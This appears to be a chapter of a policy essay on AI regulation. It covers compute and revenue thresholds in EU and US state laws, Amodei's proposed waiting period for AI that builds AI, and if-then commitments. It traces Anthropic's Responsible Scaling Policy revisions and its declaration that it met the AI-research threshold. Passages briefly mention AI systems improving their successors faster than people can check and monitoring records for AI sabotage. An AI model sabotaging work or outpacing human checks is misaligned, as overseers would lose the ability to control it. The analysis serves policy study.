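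France used a different veil for its Constitutional Council, which until 2010 could review statutes only before they took effect. Its members could not favour a particular litigant because there wasn't one yet. But they knew which government had just passed the law, so the arrangement hid the stakes for individuals much better than the stakes for political parties.

Pardons fit the hypothesis worst. Spain's 1978 constitution, written just after the Franco dictatorship, forbids general pardons, and since 2008 France's president has been able to pardon only individuals. A veil rule would allow general pardons and forbid pardons for chosen individuals. Drafters in both countries seem to have worried more about an executive who sets aside a law for everybody than about one who helps a friend.

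## Compute and revenue thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers in Brussels or Sacramento will never train an AI model, so they have no selfish stake in a law on advanced AI like the one they have in a vote on their own pay. The companies that build the models do have such a stake, and they try to influence lawmakers through lobbying, donations and promises of jobs. Several recent laws apply only to models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. Lawmakers set these thresholds without naming any company, and they set one of them above the computation used for any model then known. If the companies could not tell which of them would end up over that threshold, they would have had little to lobby for except a sensible rule.

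### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the arithmetic that computers do while training a model. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. For most language models, a good estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

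Lawmakers wanted a number that would pick out powerful models before anyone had tested them. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, calls training compute a useful proxy because it is linked to models' test scores. Developers also know it in advance. A leading chip of 2023, doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take some 800 years to reach 10^25 operations, so a company would have to deliberately run about 10,000 such chips for a month.

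The proxy gets worse as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European Union's threshold. Yet it rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took more than ten times as much compute to train.

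Companies often keep their compute figures secret, so Epoch AI has to infer them from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A company close to a threshold therefore knows which side it is on, while the legislators setting the threshold may not, which is the reverse of what a veil should do.

### Who was over each line

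| Rule | Line | Adopted | Duties for large models start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP | October 2023 | January 2024 (revoked January 2025) |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | June 2024 | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | December 2025 | January 2027 |
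| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. Negotiators settled the main terms in December 2023. Four of the models on Epoch AI's list had been announced by then: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 from the startup Inflection, and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced two days before the deal. OpenAI and Google must have known which side of the threshold they were on.

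When negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act, the French company Mistral was below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but clearly approaching it. Mistral had argued against regulating general-purpose models, and France had pressed for lighter rules. About eleven weeks after the deal, the company released Mistral Large, trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By around mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold had grown to 33, from 12 developers, and Epoch could not rule out another 22.

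President Biden's executive order came closest to hiding from its drafters whom it would affect. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. When he signed it, the largest known model, GPT-4, had used about a fifth of that. According to Epoch AI, the first model to cross the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, four weeks after President Trump revoked the order. But the order also covered plans to train such models, so a company already planning a training run above the threshold knew it would have to report.

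California used the same threshold two years later in *SB 53* (2025), when it was much easier to tell which companies it would affect. By the time Governor Newsom approved the bill on 29 September 2025, xAI had trained Grok-3 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, far over the threshold, and Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have been over it too, although Epoch AI's range for that model runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The biggest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so the other leading companies could expect to cross the threshold soon if they had not already.

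In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. It expected more than 200 by 2030.

New York and Illinois acted later still, when it was already clear which companies were leading. The sponsors do not seem to have intended to favour those companies. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. Illinois also went further than California by requiring independent audits. An earlier version of California's bill required them from 2030, but the California State Assembly records that the bill's authors dropped the requirement "to address opposition concerns".

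### Can a smaller company enter the class?

A law's threshold can be model-based or entity-based, meaning that it depends on the model or on the company. The EU's threshold is model-based, so it applies to any large enough model regardless of its developer's revenue. A revenue threshold is entity-based. California's SB 53 uses both types. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties under the law, but most apply only if the company and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

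A California Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million in July 2025 to spare smaller startups (California State Assembly, 2025), and later amendments raised it to $500 million to satisfy opponents. In New York, the legislature passed a version in June 2025 that covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Before signing it in December, Governor Hochul negotiated a switch to the revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

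The class is legally open, and in practice it is much more open than the class in the Texas law that fitted only Harris County, because AI companies grow far faster than counties. xAI had not released a model when Biden signed his order, but within sixteen months it was the first company known to have crossed the order's threshold. Companies also leave the class. Inflection was one of three developers above the EU's threshold in December 2023. The following March, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the largest models.

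A lobbyist cares most about the next year or two, and over that period the companies that a threshold will cover are fairly easy to list. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal test that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic (2026) adds that a test based on capabilities may make sense later. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts five companies that qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count looks too low, because Nvidia and ByteDance are both on Epoch AI's list and clearly have the money. But even a list of ten would be short enough for each company to know it was included.

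A revenue test protects small companies from a fixed cost that would take a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a law costs every covered company $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of that, one with $500 million pays 2%, and one with $400 million is exempt. But the test also exempts a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, however dangerous its model. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover that laboratory.

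It is less clear whether these thresholds will last. A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to cope with the growing number or raise the threshold. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust who was covered. The final version has the state's technology department recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, as the California Legislature's analysis explains, but only the legislature can make them. When legislators decide whether to raise the threshold, they and lobbyists will therefore be able to see which developers each possible number would exempt.

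A formula could avoid that, for example by covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. No one would then have to choose a new number knowing which companies it would cover. In Epoch AI's middle projection, 11 such models appear in 2030, compared with a total of 235 models above 10^26 by then. But a relative threshold would eventually stop covering a model that could help someone build a weapon, even though the model is no safer because a rival has trained a bigger one.

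### What companies did while they waited

Delaying the start of a law can make it harder for lawmakers to know whom it will affect, because companies' relative positions might change before then. California allowed three months between signing SB 53 and its taking effect, which is too short for such changes. New York allowed a year. Europe's rules for large models also took effect after a year, and most of its separate rules for "high-risk" AI were to take effect after two.

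The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, which includes software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, do not depend on compute. They were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the main start date to December 2027. Developers of AI for regulated products such as medical devices got until August 2028.

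Colorado's law on AI discrimination had a similar history. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but told legislators that he had reservations and wanted changes before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on those changes, legislators postponed the start to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

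Waiting was defensible because the technical standards that were supposed to tell European companies how to comply were late, and it would be unfair to fine a company for missing an unfinished standard. But neither delay seems to have made anyone more impartial. A bank that screened loan applicants by computer in 2024 could expect to be doing so in 2026, so it knew from the beginning that it would bear the cost. Its situation was unlikely to change in the meantime, but the law might, and the bank could spend the time trying to change it.

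A law can also use its start date to separate old models from new ones. Developers of models placed on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while developers of newer models had to comply at once. The older models are now a closed class, but before the cutoff a company could add a model to it by releasing it early. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff, which suggests that the extra time was not worth much. Companies replace their best models so often that few of those given extra time will still matter in 2027.

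California's SB 53 has no grace period of this kind, but it requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when releasing a new or substantially modified version, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A model released in 2025 and unchanged since needs no report. The company that made it can still be covered, because having trained a large model in the past is enough to make it a frontier developer. SB 53 does not punish that earlier training, but because the training counts, companies could work out before the vote which of them would be frontier developers when the law took effect.

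### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a general pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development down instead, and gives five principles for a law:

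- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block both release and training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
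- A company could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier of AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results.

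Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

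David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his objection that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September Sacks had dismissed alarm about AI as a "panic" and said developers were responsible for making AI safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

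The point about fixed costs is sound economics, but it is a weak objection to a law that exempts everybody far from the frontier. Small custom models are usually adaptations of large ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. An American law could do the same. But VandeHei and Allen note that some safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. If Congress listened to these advocates, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

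Sacks made a better argument in October about a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Grok 4 used about fifty times that much, so 10^25 is no longer the frontier. However, if the bill also has the financial test from Anthropic's June proposal, it would apply to a startup only once the startup had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

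Anthropic's earlier proposal would have covered somewhat smaller companies. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* lists the suggested cutoffs as about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending on research or capital. Raising the revenue cutoff to $500 million helped smaller companies but not Anthropic, which was going to be over either line. One would not expect that from a company trying to impose costs on smaller ones.

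Anthropic knew its own position when it wrote the draft bill. According to Huxiu, the bill would let only a federal court halt a frontier model. The government would have to show the court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Huxiu connects the court requirement with the company's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the government stopped using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic was therefore proposing to limit a kind of power that the government had just used against it.

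Critics who want strict regulation disliked the draft as much as Sacks did. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put Anthropic's business interests first and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only put the June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people assume a circulated bill states what its author is asking for.

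Both sides also knew something about who would pay for the November plan, so neither was arguing from behind a veil of ignorance. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, and it backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require disclosures similar to those it was already making. Such rules cost Anthropic less than they cost a rival that must start from nothing. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, and venture capitalists make money from the kind of startup he wants to protect. These interests don't show that either side's argument is wrong.

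The waiting period's effect on each company is harder to predict. "Significantly more capable" could mean more capable than any other company's model, in which case only the leader would have to wait, and the others could use the time to catch up. Amodei seems to consider Anthropic a leader, since he writes that it has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. On this reading, his proposed rule would hurt his own company first. If the phrase means more capable than the company's own previous model, every company near the frontier would wait in turn, and the leader would probably keep its lead.

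### What the companies still cannot foresee

The companies were less certain about the future than the lists of covered models suggest, including about when anyone would reach a given threshold. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, a model would have passed 10^26 FLOP by about March 2024, but this took eleven months longer. Epoch AI's high-scenario projection for the start of 2027 is also eight times its low-scenario one.

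That uncertainty matters less than it would in a fight over pay or election rules, because a company partly decides whether to cross the threshold. By contrast, Senator Sherman in 1886 could not choose which states would send disputed returns. A company that has ordered the chips for a larger model knows that the law will probably apply to it, even if it doesn't know exactly when. The founders of future companies, who have no lobbyists, know the least about whether it will apply to them.

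It is also uncertain which of the large companies will be ahead in two years. Companies a few months apart may change places often, which made a tilted rule less attractive in the worked model. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to support limits on whoever is ahead, since the leader may be a rival. That may be part of why several of them asked for limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global agreement to keep humans in control.

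Uncertainty about which AI company will lead does little to hide the difference between large and small companies. Google may overtake Anthropic next spring, but both will probably still be large. A bargain among the leaders could therefore be quite fair to each of them and still put too much of the burden on companies that hope to join them.

It is even easier to predict which countries' companies a rule will affect. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies' lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a wait of 60 to 90 days stopped all progress at American companies and none in China, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models. An American company may not know whether it or another American company will build the best model of 2028, but it knows that an American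 limit on the pace of AI development will apply to both of them and probably not to DeepSeek.

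## Capability thresholds in AI companies' policies

The last of Amodei's five principles relies on capability thresholds, which some AI companies have already set for themselves. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards are supposed to apply. It works as a conditional trigger, since a company has no extra obligations until the ability appears. People can accept such a rule even if they completely disagree about whether the condition will ever be met. The clearest examples of conditional triggers come from climate policy.

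### A tax that waits for the thermometer

Fagan imagines climatologists who want a carbon tax and sceptics who oppose it. Both sides base their case on scientific claims, so lawmakers could stop weighing the evidence and pass a tax that starts only if the average annual temperature reaches, say, 1.2 degrees above its pre-industrial level. The climatologists expect to get their tax, and the sceptics expect never to pay it. Fagan adds that people may be willing to consume less for the sake of a later generation if they are certain the sacrifice will do some good.

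The Canadian economist Ross McKitrick, who doubted forecasts of rapid warming, had proposed a sliding version in 2007. He suggested taxing each tonne of carbon dioxide at $20 for every degree by which recent atmospheric temperatures over the tropics exceeded a baseline, so an excess of 0.2 degrees would mean a tax of $4. People who expected little warming could support the plan because they expected the tax to stay small, and people who expected a lot could support it because they expected the tax to be large soon.

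The sliding version also works better when measurements are uncertain. An error of 0.05 degrees changes McKitrick's tax by $1, but near the threshold it could decide whether Fagan's tax exists at all. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55 degrees above the pre-industrial level, and the highest and lowest of the datasets it combined differed by more than a tenth of a degree. All of them were well above 1.2, so Fagan's tax would now be due. If they had ranged from 1.15 to 1.3, the two sides would also have argued about which dataset to use.

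### Betting against each other

A conditional trigger can resemble a veil rule because both sides accept it before they know how it will burden them. It differs from one in Fagan's example because the sceptics are confident that it won't burden them.

Suppose a rule benefits side A by 10 and harms side B by 10 if some event happens, and does the reverse if it doesn't. The two sides may hold opposite forecasts, or neither may have any idea whether the event will happen.

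| | Confident disagreement | Shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate of the chance of the event | 90% | 50% |
| B's estimate of the chance of the event | 10% | 50% |
| What A expects from the rule | +8 | 0 |
| What B expects from the rule | +8 | 0 |
| What each expects if the rule also brings a shared gain of 2 | +10 | +2 |

If the two sides have opposite forecasts, both will accept a rule that only moves 10 from one to the other, much as two people will bet on a horse race, so their agreement is no evidence that the rule is good. If they share the same uncertainty, neither has a reason to accept unless the rule offers a shared gain, so their agreement is better evidence for the rule.

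The bet is more stable while evidence is still coming in. If news raises B's estimate from 10% to 30%, B still expects to gain 4 and stays. In the other case, if similar news moves both sides' estimates from 50% to 70%, B expects to lose 4 from the rule's tilt and gain only 2 in return, so B wants to leave. With these numbers, B stops supporting the rule in that case once the chance passes 60%.

When the event happens, B faces a loss in both cases, and whether the agreement survives depends on why B objected. A sceptic who opposed the tax only because he expected no warming no longer has a reason to oppose it, but a coal company that made the same argument still does, because it never wanted to pay the tax, whether or not warming occurred. It will question the measurements or lobby for repeal, as Virginia's parties did with redistricting once they knew who would lose. A conditional trigger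 therefore settles an honest dispute about facts much better than a conflict of interest presented as one.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop if-then commitments for AI and explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. In the primer's detailed example, the capability is guiding an educated person with no specialist knowledge, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards must reliably stop even determined users from getting that help, and must make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone could run a copy). A developer that cannot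 do both should not release the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

Karnofsky recommends this as a compromise between people who think such a capability is imminent and people who think it is very far off or will never come. The first group expects important safeguards soon, and the second expects to have to do little more than some testing. This compromise belongs in the left-hand column of the table. It can work even if everyone knows their own interests, as long as the two groups are confident of different forecasts.

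A capability threshold should hold up well among outside experts, who may change their minds when a model passes the tests. A company, however, will own a new and probably very valuable model when the capability arrives, and its commitment will require it to wait. Its executives may have been sincere when they said they would stop, and may also have expected the safeguards to be ready in time.

Karnofsky anticipated much of this. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he hoped regulators would adopt the ones that proved practical, which he could imagine happening within about two years. Meanwhile, he suggested, a company could include an escape clause in its policy that let it stop complying if a rival without such a policy was close to building more capable models.

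### Not knowing who will get there first

Companies may also be unsure which of them will reach a threshold first, and that uncertainty could work as a veil. Suppose three companies consider a rule that requires the first to cross the threshold to stop and install safeguards. That company loses 9 units by stopping, each of the others gains 3 by catching up, and all three gain 2 because the technology is safer. A company that thinks each of them is equally likely to be first expects to lose 1 from the stop and gain 2 from the safety, so it accepts. A company that puts its own chance of being first above about 42% refuses.

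*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much caution to take. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The less caution the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities raises it too, so ignorance can make the race safer.

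A small case shows how. Let there be two teams, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and let caution run from 0 to 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution, and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster | Each team's chance of a safe win |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
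| Only their own capability | 33% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 29% |

Two teams in a race are both better off if neither knows how capable either team is. A team without this knowledge gains too little from being less cautious to make it worthwhile, because a small change in speed seldom decides a race between teams that may be far apart. A team that learns it is weak has almost no chance of winning unless it is less cautious. If both teams know both capabilities, the team behind will abandon caution altogether, so the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

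This is awkward for capability thresholds because a company has to test its models to find out whether it has crossed one. If it publishes the results, its rivals learn how close they are. The first row is also impossible in practice, since every company knows a good deal about its own models. However, the theoretical model contains no rules, and its teams choose their levels of caution one at a time, after receiving any information. If they could agree on a level of caution beforehand, and somebody enforced it, later information would do much less harm.

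An if-then commitment in a company's own policy covers only that company, which knows who will have to stop, so it is not an agreement of that kind. A rival that writes a similar policy may revise it the following week. The veil in the three-company example works only if the same rule binds all three, because each company accepts the risk of having to stop in return for the chance that another company will have to.

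### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that the original used if-then commitments to address risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. Each set of safeguards had an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause, which gave its staff a strong reason to finish them.

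The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A footnote in later versions made a broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

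Anthropic began changing its policy early on. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and reported several lapses, which are listed on the policy's update page (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and one set was not designed to show, as the policy required, that models were a safe distance below the threshold. These lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it dealt with some of them by changing the rule. The new version extended the interval between tests to six months.

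The first trigger came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan users' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work, because Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build these defences, and they turned out to be affordable.

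Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The threats it covered already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may well have been sensible, since sophisticated insiders are very hard to stop. But when Anthropic made the change, it could see which model was coming and which parts of the standard would be difficult to meet.

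### Version 3.0

The threshold for AI research, which concerns models that can speed up the building of their own successors, was harder to deal with. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

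Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. The policy no longer contains a general commitment to pause, but an appendix keeps a much narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

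Anthropic's first reason for the change is that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

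Its second reason is that nobody else was bound. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the US government moved towards promoting AI rather than restraining it. One company might be unable to put some of the higher-level safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard that would stop the most capable state hackers and concluded that it is "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told the magazine TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid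 slowing development* repeats the remark.

OpenAI had already prepared for the same problem. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. This clause is a second conditional trigger, which can partly switch off the first. The required announcement makes it better than silent backsliding. But OpenAI decides whether the condition has been met, and it will do so when a competitor has just released something OpenAI's customers might prefer.

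The third reason is that a company which must stop when it crosses a threshold has a strong incentive not to declare that it has crossed. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, argued this in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, as part of his defense of the new version. Suppose a company expects to lose 50, in harm and embarrassment, if it ignores a threshold that it has crossed. If crossing requires only filters, and the company would lose 5 by installing them, it should do so as soon as it sees a 10% chance that it has crossed. If crossing requires a pause, and the company would lose 40 by pausing, it will wait until it is 80% sure. If it would lose 60 by pausing, it will never declare voluntarily. Where the evidence is as unclear as it is in biology, a company can remain unsure for a long time.

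This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own thresholds, but a weaker one for removing the pause, since someone else could judge them.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself not to change the policy.

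In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people believing them. In a follow-up, he says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, but that is little comfort to someone who chose to work there because the company had promised to stop.

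Karnofsky is right about the text. But the footnote covered the case where a rival passed a threshold without proper safeguards and endangered the world, and it required Anthropic to admit the danger and lobby for regulation. Anthropic used its general power to rewrite the policy instead of declaring that this had happened and lowering its requirements under the exception. If that power had no limits, the pause was only a statement of what the company intended, and Anthropic had received credit for a firmer commitment than it had made.

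In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet and give it a mixed assessment. A Risk Report has to explain how a model's abilities, the ways people could misuse it and the existing safeguards fit together, which is more informative than a finding that the model is under a threshold. Outside review has already been somewhat useful. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think the first report adequately supported its conclusion that Claude models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Under the new policy, however, a bad review embarrasses the company but does not stop it from going ahead.

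Anthropic has kept revising its policy. Version 3.1, in April 2026, defined the AI research threshold more clearly and stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

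### The AI research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would otherwise. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of that increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

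In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself.

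The difference between a factor of 1.97 and a factor of 2 is too small to measure reliably. If a pause had depended on it, billions of dollars would have been at stake. A graduated rule like McKitrick's would have avoided this, for example by requiring more security staff or a longer wait for each additional tenth of a point of acceleration.

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks. In the first version of the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale, on 26 October, it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. The next day it said that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because the second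 was about a trend rather than a single model.

Using expectations is sensible, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. But relying on expectations also makes the finding very hard to check. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them, because the company redacted material that it said might help other developers progress faster.

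The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, although it could easily have called the evidence inconclusive. But legal liability could also explain the declaration. Zinner found it only in the filing, not in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million of the company's own shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document, but nobody could sue Anthropic for being too slow to declare a threshold in a voluntary policy. The threat of liability may therefore have influenced the company more than the policy did.

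Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It said it was evaluating the implications. Under the policy, it plans to keep records of all critical development work, search them with AI for signs of sabotage or theft, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Twenty days later, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks anyway. Lotz reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that it is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is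 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

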